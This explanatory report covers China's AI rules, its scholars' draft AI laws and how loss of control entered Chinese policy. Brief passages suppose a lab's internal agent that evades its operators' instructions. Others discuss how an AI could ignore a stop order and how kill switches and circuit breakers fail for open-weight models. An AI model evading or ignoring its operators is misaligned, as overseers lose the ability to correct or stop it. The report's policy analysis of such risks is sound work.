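# China's November 2026 plan for AI safety legislation from development to deployment

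## Who makes AI rules in China and which rules are already in force

China has no single national AI law. It regulates AI through ministry rules, each covering one kind of online service or content, along with technical standards and older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the innovation and high-tech department of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, said the country is speeding up AI legislation. The plan also includes safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, sandboxes for particular sectors, periodic review, and disclosure of risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. No draft text has surfaced, so the best way to judge what the plan would add is to compare it with the rules already in force.

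Lifecycle rules apply at every stage of an AI system, from data and training through release, operation and withdrawal. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under supervision, with limited scope and adapted rules. A risk is a harm that might happen, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, and an incident is an event in which an AI system has caused harm or breached security. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

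### The ranks of Chinese rules

The Legislation Law sets out who may make each kind of rule and which rule prevails in a conflict. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), an analysis of the law's latest amendment, calls it China's "statutory constitution" of lawmaking in its title. Five kinds of document matter for AI.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Everyone within its scope |
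| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Regulations on protecting minors online | Everyone within its scope, as long as it fits the laws above it |
| Ministry measure or "provisions" | One or more ministries | Generative AI measures of 2023 | The companies and users it covers |
| National standard | The state standards authorities, usually on a committee's draft | Labelling standard GB 45438-2025 | Companies, if the standard is mandatory |
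| Policy plan | The State Council or a ministry | "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 | Officials, who must carry it out |

Almost everything specific to AI is in the third row or below. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, describes the system as ministry rules and other regulatory documents under three statutes: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Because these statutes deal with networks and data, the AI rules under them mostly treat AI as something a company offers online. Because the rules rank below the statutes, ministries set only small fines in them and refer to the statutes for heavier penalties.

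Standards are either mandatory (with numbers beginning "GB") or recommended ("GB/T"). The basic security requirements for generative AI services, which cover training data, the model and safety measures, are a recommended standard. *AI laws and regulation in China*, an overview by the law firm CMS, notes that recommended standards are in principle not binding, though companies commonly use them as a guide to compliance.

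### Which body does what

The NPC Standing Committee is the legislature's permanent body and passes most national laws. It normally considers a bill at three sessions, a process that typically takes six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer. Before a government bill reaches the committee, the Ministry of Justice reviews the text for the State Council, as it does with administrative regulations.

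The NDRC can draft and coordinate policy but cannot pass laws. It has already co-signed the 2023 measures on generative AI and the 2026 rules on human-like chatbots, though it was not the lead agency for either.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online services, leads AI regulation. It writes most of the AI rules together with other ministries, runs enforcement campaigns and keeps the public list of approved generative AI services. It is also the office of the Communist Party's commission on cybersecurity, and its provincial branches handle much of the paperwork. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the AI industry, its technical standards and the use of AI in manufacturing and other sectors.

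TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, including most of those on AI safety. Ministry measures tend to state a duty in a sentence and leave the method to a standard, which gives TC260 more influence than it may appear to have. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) describes how this worked for the 2025 content-labelling rules. TC260 and the market regulator finalised a mandatory standard on how to make the labels, and it took effect on the same day as the measures.

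### Five binding rules, 2022 to 2026

The oldest of the five took effect on 1 March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that ranks, filters, personalises or generates what people see online. Providers must let users switch off personalisation, must not use a customer's habits to set unfair prices, and must regularly check their models and data. Those whose services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must also register with the CAC and carry out a security assessment (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The provisions do not define this phrase, but it points to services through which many people could form or spread opinions. Every later rule on generated content relies on it, directly or by reference. For a range of breaches that no higher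 law punishes, including failure to register, officials first warn the company and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

Rules on deep synthesis took effect next, on 10 January 2023. The term covers the use of deep learning or virtual reality to make text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, so it includes ordinary text generation as well as deepfakes. Under the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, providers must check users' real identities, keep logs and label content that could mislead the public. Tools that edit faces or voices need a security assessment, a duty that also applies to firms supplying the technology behind the service. The provisions set no fines themselves, so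 officials impose penalties under other laws and regulations, with heavier punishment where the consequences were serious.

The central text is still the generative AI measures, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the duties in full:

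- Providers must use training data and base models from lawful sources, and set clear rules for the people who label the data.
- They must keep out content that the state prohibits, such as incitement to subversion.
- When illegal output appears, they must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities.
- Inspectors may ask them to explain where the training data came from and how the algorithm works.
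- Services that meet the public-opinion test must pass through security assessment and filing.

For penalties, the measures again refer to higher laws, namely the three statutes and the law on scientific progress. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly and order corrections, but they cannot fine it under the measures alone. In serious cases they can suspend the service, which is the most damaging of these sanctions for a company that depends on its chatbot.

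Labelling rules followed on 1 September 2025 and apply to services already covered by the first three sets of rules. Each generated file needs a hidden label in its metadata that identifies the provider, and content that might mislead people also needs a visible label. Social platforms must check what users upload and mark it as generated, possibly generated or suspected of being generated, depending on the evidence. A provider may supply content without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, but must then keep the logs for at least six months. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) handles penalties by referring to other rules, as the deep synthesis rules do.

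The newest rules, on human-like interactive services, took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Customer-service bots, work assistants and tutoring tools are exempt unless they do the same. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, may not make replacing users' social lives a goal of the service, and must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems about to attempt suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft also required a human to take over the conversation. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, lists this among several demands that the Cyberspace Administration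 of China softened because industry would have struggled to meet them at scale, while it tightened the protection of children. Rules that officials have described but not yet published in draft may change in similar ways.

Penalties under the 2026 measures start with a warning and a possible halt to new sign-ups. A provider that refuses to comply can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and lose the right to run the service. If the breach endangered life or health and harm resulted, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). That is the largest fine that any of the five rules sets by itself, and it is very small for a large AI company. A national law could set much higher fines.

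In spring 2026, the CAC was also seeking public comment on a draft of similar rules for digital virtual humans, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026).

### One chatbot, from assessment to annual review

A company that builds a companion chatbot, a character with a name and personality, has nothing to file while only its own staff use the bot. It should still keep good records, because once it becomes a provider it must be able to show that its training data came from lawful sources, that it cleaned and labelled the data, and that it checked the safety of any synthetic data.

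Before launch, the company carries out its own security assessment and sends the report to the provincial branch of the CAC. The CAC can demand a new assessment. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the 2026 measures, lists the required contents, which include safeguards, training data handling, how the bot recognises and responds to a user in crisis, users' numbers, ages and hours of use, protection of minors and the elderly, and complaint handling.

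The company then files, or registers, its algorithm or generative AI service with the CAC. If it trained its own model, it files the service and the CAC completes the process nationally. If the bot calls another firm's filed model through an interface, the company registers with the local branch instead. Under the 2022 provisions, the company must also file the algorithm separately within ten working days of starting the service. This filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment report and, since 2025, material on how the company labels content. The authorities have 30 working days to issue a number or explain what is missing.

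The rules therefore allow a provider to file its algorithm after launch, but app stores make this difficult. They must check the assessment and filing status of a human-like service, and reject, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. Once online, the app must show the name of its model and its filing or registration number prominently or on its product page.

The company must complete a new assessment for the CAC when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, whichever comes first. The second figure is small for a consumer app in China. The company must also complete one if it adds a related new function, if new technology significantly changes the service, or if a security risk arises that could affect national security or the public interest. Each year, the provincial branch reviews the assessment reports on paper and the CAC checks the filing.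 If the company skipped an assessment, officials can order one and visit the premises. When the company closes the bot, it must tell users in advance if possible and cancel the algorithm filing within 20 working days.

By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had completed filing for 1,245 generative AI services, and local branches had registered 955 applications built on filed models, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was a human-like interactive service.

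### Development and testing inside the company

Nearly all these duties begin when a company offers a service to the public. Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without providing it to the public in mainland China. The 2026 measures have no such clause, but they also apply only to services offered to the public, and Latham & Watkins concludes that they probably would not cover internal use and research.

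None of the five rules would require a laboratory to file a model it uses only internally or to assess that model's security. This holds even if the model is much stronger than anything the laboratory sells and the laboratory finds that it evades its operators' instructions while working as an agent on the company's servers. General rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents might apply if the event damaged a network. The duties on training data do cover development, but only for companies that later offer a service, and they mainly concern the legality and quality of the data.

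"Lifecycle" has so far had a narrower meaning than the word might suggest. Article 10 of the human-like measures makes providers responsible for safety throughout the life of the service. It names deployment, operation, upgrade and termination in an open-ended list that does not mention training or pre-release testing. The measures also set a small precedent for sandboxes by directing the CAC to promote a shared platform where providers can choose to test their products.

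In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued ethics review measures that do cover research. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to examine AI projects that may pose ethical risks before the work proceeds. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. CMS identifies highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at stake as ethically sensitive, which is fairly close to the concern about loss of control.

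The strength of this check depends on who conducts it. The institution's own committee, or a service centre it hires, conducts the first review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes the whole scheme as turning ethics into a capability that companies can outsource. A service centre may also conduct the expert review, but AI Safety in China notes that the final text bars it from doing both for the same project. Standards for how reviewers should judge risks were still being planned that spring.

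## Efforts to write a national AI law, 2023 to October 2026

A statute could raise the current small fines and strengthen the light duties that apply before a product's release. The Chinese government has planned such a statute, the Artificial Intelligence Law (AI Law), on and off since 2023.

### The AI Law in the yearly plans

Each year the State Council publishes a plan of bills and regulations for its ministries to prepare, and the NPC Standing Committee publishes its own agenda. Including a bill in either one is a statement of intent, but bills can stay listed for years or be dropped without explanation.

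The State Council listed a draft AI Law in its 2023 and 2024 plans among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee. In 2025 it stopped naming the bill and promised instead to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, describes a pivot from a standalone law to promoting AI within the existing legal system. The new wording was a much weaker commitment, because the government could fulfil it by amending another law or issuing ministry rules, without submitting an AI Law to the legislature.

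Members of the NPC had meanwhile been proposing an AI Law on their own initiative. Their proposals go to the legislature's special committees, which report on them at the end of the year. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* lists the AI Law among the closely watched projects on which the committees gave no meaningful update.

The bill returned gradually in 2026. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reports that on 9 March Zhao Leji, chairman of the Standing Committee, told the NPC's annual session that the legislature would step up research on AI legislation. It also reports that he named several other laws that the legislature planned to write that year, rather than only study, including one on finance and one on cross-border corruption.

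The State Council and the Standing Committee both released their annual legislative plans on 11 May, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) records. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars, quotes the passages on AI. The State Council promised to improve AI governance and "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI". It also promised to speed up work on laws covering what it called the common elements of AI (data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply chains) and the most important uses. The Standing Committee listed AI among its preparatory items, asked the relevant bodies to press ahead with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review "as circumstances warrant".

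The State Council's plan brought back the word "comprehensive" but didn't name the bill. According to National Law Review (2026), the sentence on comprehensive legislation is in the plan's preface. The plan also matches the legislature's only loosely, because the State Council promised to move quickly while the legislature, which has to pass the law, set no date for considering it.

### The first two scholars' drafts

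The government has not published a draft, but at least four groups of scholars have written their own. These drafts have no legal force, but they are the best guide to what a Chinese AI law might contain, partly because some of their drafters advise the government on AI policy.

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, released the first in August 2023. An English text is available as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Seven experts led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law released the second in March 2024. An English text is available as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*.

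| | CASS model law 1.0 (2023) | Scholars' draft (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development, provision and use of AI in mainland China, and activity abroad that affects China | The same, minus personal use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI |
| Licensing | A permit for anything on a "negative list", filing for everything else | A licence only where another law or regulation requires one, registration for "critical AI" |
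| High-risk AI | Safety assessments, technical records, and people able to take over at any time | A named safety officer, a risk assessment every year, an emergency plan |
| General-purpose models | Oversight by a mostly external body and a yearly public report | Large models count as critical AI; developers of general AI report safety assessments to regulators |
| Liability for harm | A developer or provider that broke its duties pays unless it proves it was not at fault | A provider pays if it broke its duties; for critical AI, it pays unless it proves it was not at fault |
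| Open source | Encouragement, but no exemption | Exempt |
| Highest general fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue |

The negative list is the strictest measure in either text. A new National AI Office would decide which products and services are so important, or so dangerous if attacked or misused, that a company needs a permit before starting development, not just before launch. Applicants would have to be legal entities established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and show that they had specialist safety staff and an emergency plan. The office would normally decide within 45 days, with a possible extension of ten. Depending on what the office put on the list, the permit requirement could cover a handful of products or much of Chinese AI research.

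The 2024 draft by Zhang and others dropped the negative list and kept the existing ministries in charge, each in its own field, under a coordinating body. Its critical AI category covers systems in critical infrastructure, systems with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large general models on which others build products) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The draft gives no figures for that level. The authorities would decide which systems are critical and notify their providers, who would then have seven working days to register.

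Both drafts go further than the rules now in force, but only the CASS text would clearly cover the laboratory from the previous section, which trains a powerful model and uses it only internally. Under that text, the laboratory would need a permit in advance if the model fell on the negative list. Even if the model were not on the list, the laboratory would have to manage risks during design, training and testing and accept the outside oversight body. The 2024 text would require the developer of a critical model to assess its risks every year and report to the authorities. But it also exempts "AI scientific research activities" without defining them, so a company could argue that an unreleased model is research.

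The open-source exemption raises a similar difficulty. Article 95 of the 2024 draft exempts "free and open-source AI" from the law, while Article 50 counts very large foundation models as critical. A very large model that anyone can download free of charge seems to fit both descriptions. If Article 95 prevails, the most capable open-weight models would be exempt from the strictest duties. The draft also does not settle how to treat a company that gives away a model's parameters but charges for access to the same model on its own servers. A separate liability clause, which also exempts open-source models, makes the provider of a foundation model share the blame if it knows, or should know, that a customer is using the model to break the law and does nothing.

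Both drafts address human control. The CASS draft makes it a general principle that people can always supervise and control AI. The 2024 draft would require developers of general AI to use "value alignment", meaning methods that make a system's aims match human ones, and to assess safety regularly. It defines general AI simply as AI with broad cognitive abilities that can be applied in several fields, so some models already on sale would arguably qualify.

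Much of what Wang Ruomeng outlined on 3 November 2026 has a counterpart in these texts. The CASS draft requires risk management over the whole life of a system, an audit at least every two years, and reports of security incidents to the authorities. Providers must also tell users about an incident, unless they can prevent any real harm to those users. The 2024 draft requires companies to report major incidents, and those with critical AI must also disclose risks to their users. Both drafts provide for supervised trials with reduced liability. Chinese lawyers had therefore worked out versions of these measures more than two years before the announcement. The overlap does not prove that officials copied from the scholars, since similar ideas also appear in foreign laws and in Chinese cybersecurity rules.

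The fines would also be much larger. A fine of 50 million yuan, about $7 million at the 2024 exchange rate, is 250 times the largest that any of the five current AI rules sets by itself. For a company with high revenue, a fine of 4% or 5% of that revenue could be far more.

Neither text was ready for enactment. In the CASS draft, the article that punishes companies for working without a permit refers to Article 32, on the public's right to ask the regulator for explanations, instead of Article 24, which contains the permit requirement. The academy's group later published version 2.0, which *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (杨, 张, 周 and colleagues, 2024) discusses alongside the 2024 scholars' draft. The journal's editors wrote in their introduction that most academics now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

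### The drafts of 2026

Scholars at Nanjing University released a shorter draft, "AI Basic Law 1.0", on 9 April 2026. It has 13 pages, while its predecessors have about 30 each. According to AI Safety in China, the lead author, Chen Kun, had argued for a basic law alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and the use of AI by public bodies. The draft is that basic law, so it sets out principles and leaves the detail to later rules.

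The draft sorts AI by use and effect. Prohibited uses include terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. The high-risk group covers activities that affect life, safety, major property or basic rights, as well as AI in fields such as courts, schools, hiring, finance and health care. A general-purpose model could also fall into this group because of its capabilities. The group includes systems that can spread content on a large scale, make automated decisions or mobilise society, if they may cause systemic risk. Developers, providers, deployers and users each have separate duties. The draft is so short that companies would probably need further rules on licensing, liability and open source to know what to do.

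Zhejiang University's draft is longer, at 99 articles in eight chapters. Four law and legislation institutes presented version 1.0 on 24 September 2026, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), although much of the press coverage came in October. In an interview with the outlet about the draft, the legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia traced AI's risks to a mismatch between what a system can do, how well it understands, and the task people give it, and did not see simple restriction as the answer. An essay in a Hong Kong journal, *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026), develops the same idea. It criticises laws built around a list of risks for treating all AI systems alike, despite their differences in ability and setting. On this view, a capable system can be safe in one job and unsafe in another, so regulators should ask whether the system fits the job.

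Scholars cited in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (易 and 单, 2026), a report for the magazine Caixin, say the Zhejiang group's draft gives users specific rights and also offers remedies for three business complaints: duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms. The group therefore seems unlikely to use a broad permit system like the one in the CASS text as a model.

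Version 2.0 followed on 7 November and concentrated on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026), the revision deals with everyday disputes, such as whether the user must bear the cost if an agent orders the wrong meal, whether asking an agent to make a payment gives it legal authority to act for the user towards others, and whether the user's consent is enough to override a platform's refusal to let an agent in. None of these questions was prominent in 2023, when drafters had chatbots and recommendation systems in mind. A law passed then might already have needed amending, which is one of the main arguments against passing one early.

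### Adding AI to the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature has already tried adding AI to an existing law instead of writing a new one. On 28 October 2025 it amended the Cybersecurity Law to include Article 20, on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the article, the state undertakes to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power. It also undertakes to improve ethical norms, strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks, and encourage the use of AI in managing cybersecurity.

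All of these are tasks for the state. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion. AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no binding duties for developers and does not address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The newsletter interprets the amendment as part of a wider preference for adding AI provisions to existing laws rather than passing a new one.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, values Article 20 more highly, and in the Legal Daily interview calls the new provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. The two assessments are compatible. Article 20 gives companies no new duties, but it puts AI risk monitoring into a national statute for the first time, and ministries can cite it when they write their own rules. Adding a paragraph to the Cybersecurity Law was relatively simple because it required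 little of companies. Permits, liability rules and duties during training would be harder to fit into a law written for networks.

### One law or many

One argument for a single law is that AI risks cross the boundaries between ministries, while each ministry regulates its own field. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) warns that this leaves gaps and can make a company answer the same question several times. Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui, the lead drafters of the first two scholars' texts, argued in *Science* in 2025 for simpler and more consistent rules, possibly through a consolidated AI law. Their co-authors included staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, so at least some people in the industry see advantages in one statute. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the *Science* article praises the freedom that current rules give to research and open-source models, but suggests more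 caution with frontier models because someone could use them to cause extreme harm.

Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University's law school, wants a framework law that leaves room for trial and error. It would name the values and interests that everyone in the industry must respect, and set out who decides which questions and by what procedure. Assigning these powers through ministry rules is hard, because one ministry cannot assign powers to another.

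Legal rank also matters in court. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted by Procuratorate Daily, gives the example of copyrighted books in training data. The 2023 generative AI measures forbid companies to infringe intellectual property, and a judge may consult them when deciding how careful a company should have been. But they are only ministry rules, so the judge cannot base a finding of infringement directly on them. This is a good argument for a statute, though not necessarily an AI statute. Zeng proposes revising the Copyright Law and adding guidance from the courts. The 2024 scholars' draft would settle the matter in the AI Law by letting developers train on copyrighted works without permission or payment in many cases if they clearly mark the source.

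Zhi Zhenfeng makes the fullest case for waiting. Zhi argues that China should continue with small, quick rules for particular problems, which Zhi says have worked so far, and write a unified law when conditions are ripe. In Zhi's view, industries differ so much that a law covering all of them risks offering only vague principles, while court cases and local experiments can supply evidence for a later national law. Before that law is written, Zhi wants legislators to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the present rules perform. These conditions are reasonable, but the technology keeps changing, so a government that waited for all three could wait indefinitely.

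According to AI Safety in China, two articles in state media argued more bluntly in April 2026 that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. About a month later, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation. Officials and their advisers had evidently not reached a settled view.

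Some people do not fit on one side. Zhang Linghan, who led the 2024 draft, tells an international audience in *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) that China stands out for its rapid response to concrete problems, not for a single overarching law. The essay describes how China has regulated so far, and someone can admire that record and still want a statute to consolidate it. Zhi, who advocates patience, also wants to raise algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from ministry rules to a higher legal rank over the next three to five years.

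The most relevant official view comes from an article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which does legal work for the NPC Standing Committee. The article appeared in the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society* and builds on a 2024 speech. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) describes Wang's position as a tailored approach that adds new priorities but continues earlier policy thinking. Wang wrote as an individual official, and the article is not a Standing Committee decision. It still suggests that, only weeks before the committee placed AI among its preparatory items, some of the legislature's staff preferred continuity to a sweeping new code.

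The disagreement reflects the Collingridge dilemma, which several experts raised with Procuratorate Daily. Early on, a technology is easy to regulate, but nobody knows which harms will matter. Once the harms are clear, people and companies depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Supporters of immediate legislation worry more about acting too late, while those who prefer to wait worry more about regulating before the harms are known. The dilemma is sharper for loss of control than for misleading labels. A ministry can correct a poor labelling rule after a year of complaints, but correcting a rule may not help once people can no longer stop an AI system.

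Much of the dispute is in practice about whether a general AI law should come first, as a frame for other rules, or last, as a summary of what worked. *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (徐 and 张, 2024) had already proposed a general law combined with specific rules, and the Nanjing draft has a similar design. In its 2026 plan, the State Council also promises both comprehensive legislation and separate laws for data, computing power and important uses. Local governments are meanwhile writing their own AI laws, which *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, presents as exploratory work for national safety rules. None of these proposals or local laws settles when the general law should come.

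### What "accelerate" meant before November

Wang Ruomeng's November promise to speed up legislation repeated one made several months earlier. On 12 March 2026, three days after Zhao Leji had spoken only of research, Justice Minister He Rong said the ministry would step up legislation in emerging fields including AI and the low-altitude economy, meaning drones and other low-flying aircraft. In the rest of the programme, reported in MLex's *China to accelerate AI legislation, revise road-traffic safety law this year* (2026), the minister named a traffic law to revise and airspace regulations to write, but no AI bill. The statement still carries some weight because the ministry reviews government bills.

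The NPC's March session also dealt with the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026), which sets national priorities up to 2030. Its section on digital regulation calls for better AI laws, policies and ethical norms, and for stronger systems of algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment. It also calls on the government to promote risk management over the whole life of AI systems and build up monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The government is to explore who owns what AI generates and how developers, operators and users should share responsibility. The section does not mention an AI Law, and ministries could carry out most of these tasks through rules and standards. Lifecycle risk management was therefore national policy well before November.

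Wang Ruomeng, in the same NDRC post, spoke about legislation at a Shanghai government press conference on 7 July. *国家发改委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026) records the five lines of work Wang presented for the AI industry: innovation, applications, cooperation within the industry, international openness, and safety and control. Legislation came under safety and control. Wang said the government would accelerate legislation to prevent data misuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks, and to ensure that people use and control AI. Existing rules already address the specific risks in part. Human control was a general aim, with no measure attached.

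On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, held a briefing on the economy. ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported in its headline that the commission would speed up the legislative process for the AI Law, but the remarks in the article are about monitoring technology, warning of risks, responding to emergencies and dealing with AI's effects on jobs. MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026) confirms that NDRC officials promised at the briefing to advance AI legislation, but there is less evidence that they meant a single statute with that title. Jiang also praised DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which the legislation would bind, for releasing open-source models with around a trillion parameters.

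In practice, "accelerate" had meant moving from research in March to research and drafting in May, followed by two public reminders in July. This was progress, since the Standing Committee had asked for a text as well as studies. But the committee had set no date for reviewing a draft, and the government had not published one by the end of October.

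## How loss of control entered Chinese policy, 2024 to July 2026

China's current AI rules mostly apply once a company offers a service to the public. Whether a new law also covers development depends partly on how seriously Chinese officials take loss of control.

The Chinese term for loss of control is 失控 (*shikong*). Chinese diplomats were raising the idea abroad by 2023. That July, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, collects this and similar statements. Within China, the idea is easiest to follow in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document that TC260, the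 cybersecurity standards committee, first issued in 2024 and has revised every September since.

### The safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025

The first two versions of the framework do not bind companies. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, both during China's annual cybersecurity week. The CAC guided the project, and the national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0. Alibaba and Huawei are listed among the contributors to version 2.0, so companies that may have to follow later rules helped describe the risks.

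Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* sorts the risks in version 1.0 of the framework into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or a model whose reasoning nobody can explain. Application risks come from its use, such as deepfakes and failures in critical infrastructure. Derivative risks are indirect effects on society, such as job losses, the electricity use of data centres and students' loss of creativity. This group also includes loss of control, as an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness beyond human control.

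Self-awareness is a poor starting point for a safety rule because regulators have no agreed way to measure it, and an AI agent could ignore an order to stop without being self-aware. It would be much easier to write a standard that tests whether operators can interrupt a system.

Version 2.0 still mentions self-awareness but contains more on control. Its appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that people should build control systems into "critical stages" of AI systems and keep the final decision. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) point to the countermeasures in Version 2.0 for "extreme situations", which are circuit breakers and "one-click control". A circuit breaker halts an AI system when it crosses a set limit, while one-click control would presumably let an operator stop it at once.

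Both devices depend on someone noticing the problem or setting the right limit in advance. They also assume that the system runs only on machines its operator controls. This is often untrue of open-weight models, because the developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Version 2.0 discusses open-weight models, mainly because defects can spread to everything built on them and criminals can retrain them. It proposes stronger assessment of such defects, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

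The new version also gives more than 30 instructions, covering every stage of a system's life. The examples in the table come from Geopolitechs.

| Stage | Example of a measure in version 2.0 | What it could do for human control |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A way to roll back to an earlier version | Lets developers undo a change that made the model behave badly |
| Deployment | Checks for vulnerabilities in third-party tools | Closes some routes that an attacker, or the system itself, could exploit |
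| Operation | Logs and watermarks | Leaves a record of what the system did |
| Use | Advice against entering sensitive data or relying on AI too much | Little directly, though it may keep users alert |

Most of this is good software security practice and would be useful even without concerns about loss of control. Geopolitechs lists kill switches separately, among the technical measures. The principle about "critical stages" does not name the stages, so a company could satisfy it with a human check just before release and none during training.

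In version 2.0, the English phrase "loss of control" also appears in a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The concern there is that terrorists will obtain dangerous knowledge through AI. The remedy also differs, as developers are to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. Counting how often the phrase appears in Chinese policy would therefore mix up two separate problems.

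Non-binding documents can still lead to rules. TC260 published a draft plan of AI safety standards four months after version 1.0, and the labelling standard described earlier has since taken effect. Version 2.0 proposes grading AI systems by how intelligent they are, what they are for and how widely people use them. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an expert commentary on version 2.0, considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes. But the document covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect politically sensitive content to remain the leading concern of Chinese AI regulation.

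### The Politburo sessions of April 2025 and January 2026

The Politburo consists of the Communist Party's 24 top officials. From time to time it holds a study session, where an expert lectures and Xi Jinping, the party leader and president, speaks. The choice of topic is a signal to the rest of the government.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the topic since 2018. Xi spoke of unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. According to AI Safety in China, this was the first time the Chinese government had called AI risks "unprecedented", and the list of safety mechanisms was one of the most specific in a high-level document up to then. In 2024 a major party meeting had promised only "oversight systems to ensure AI safety".

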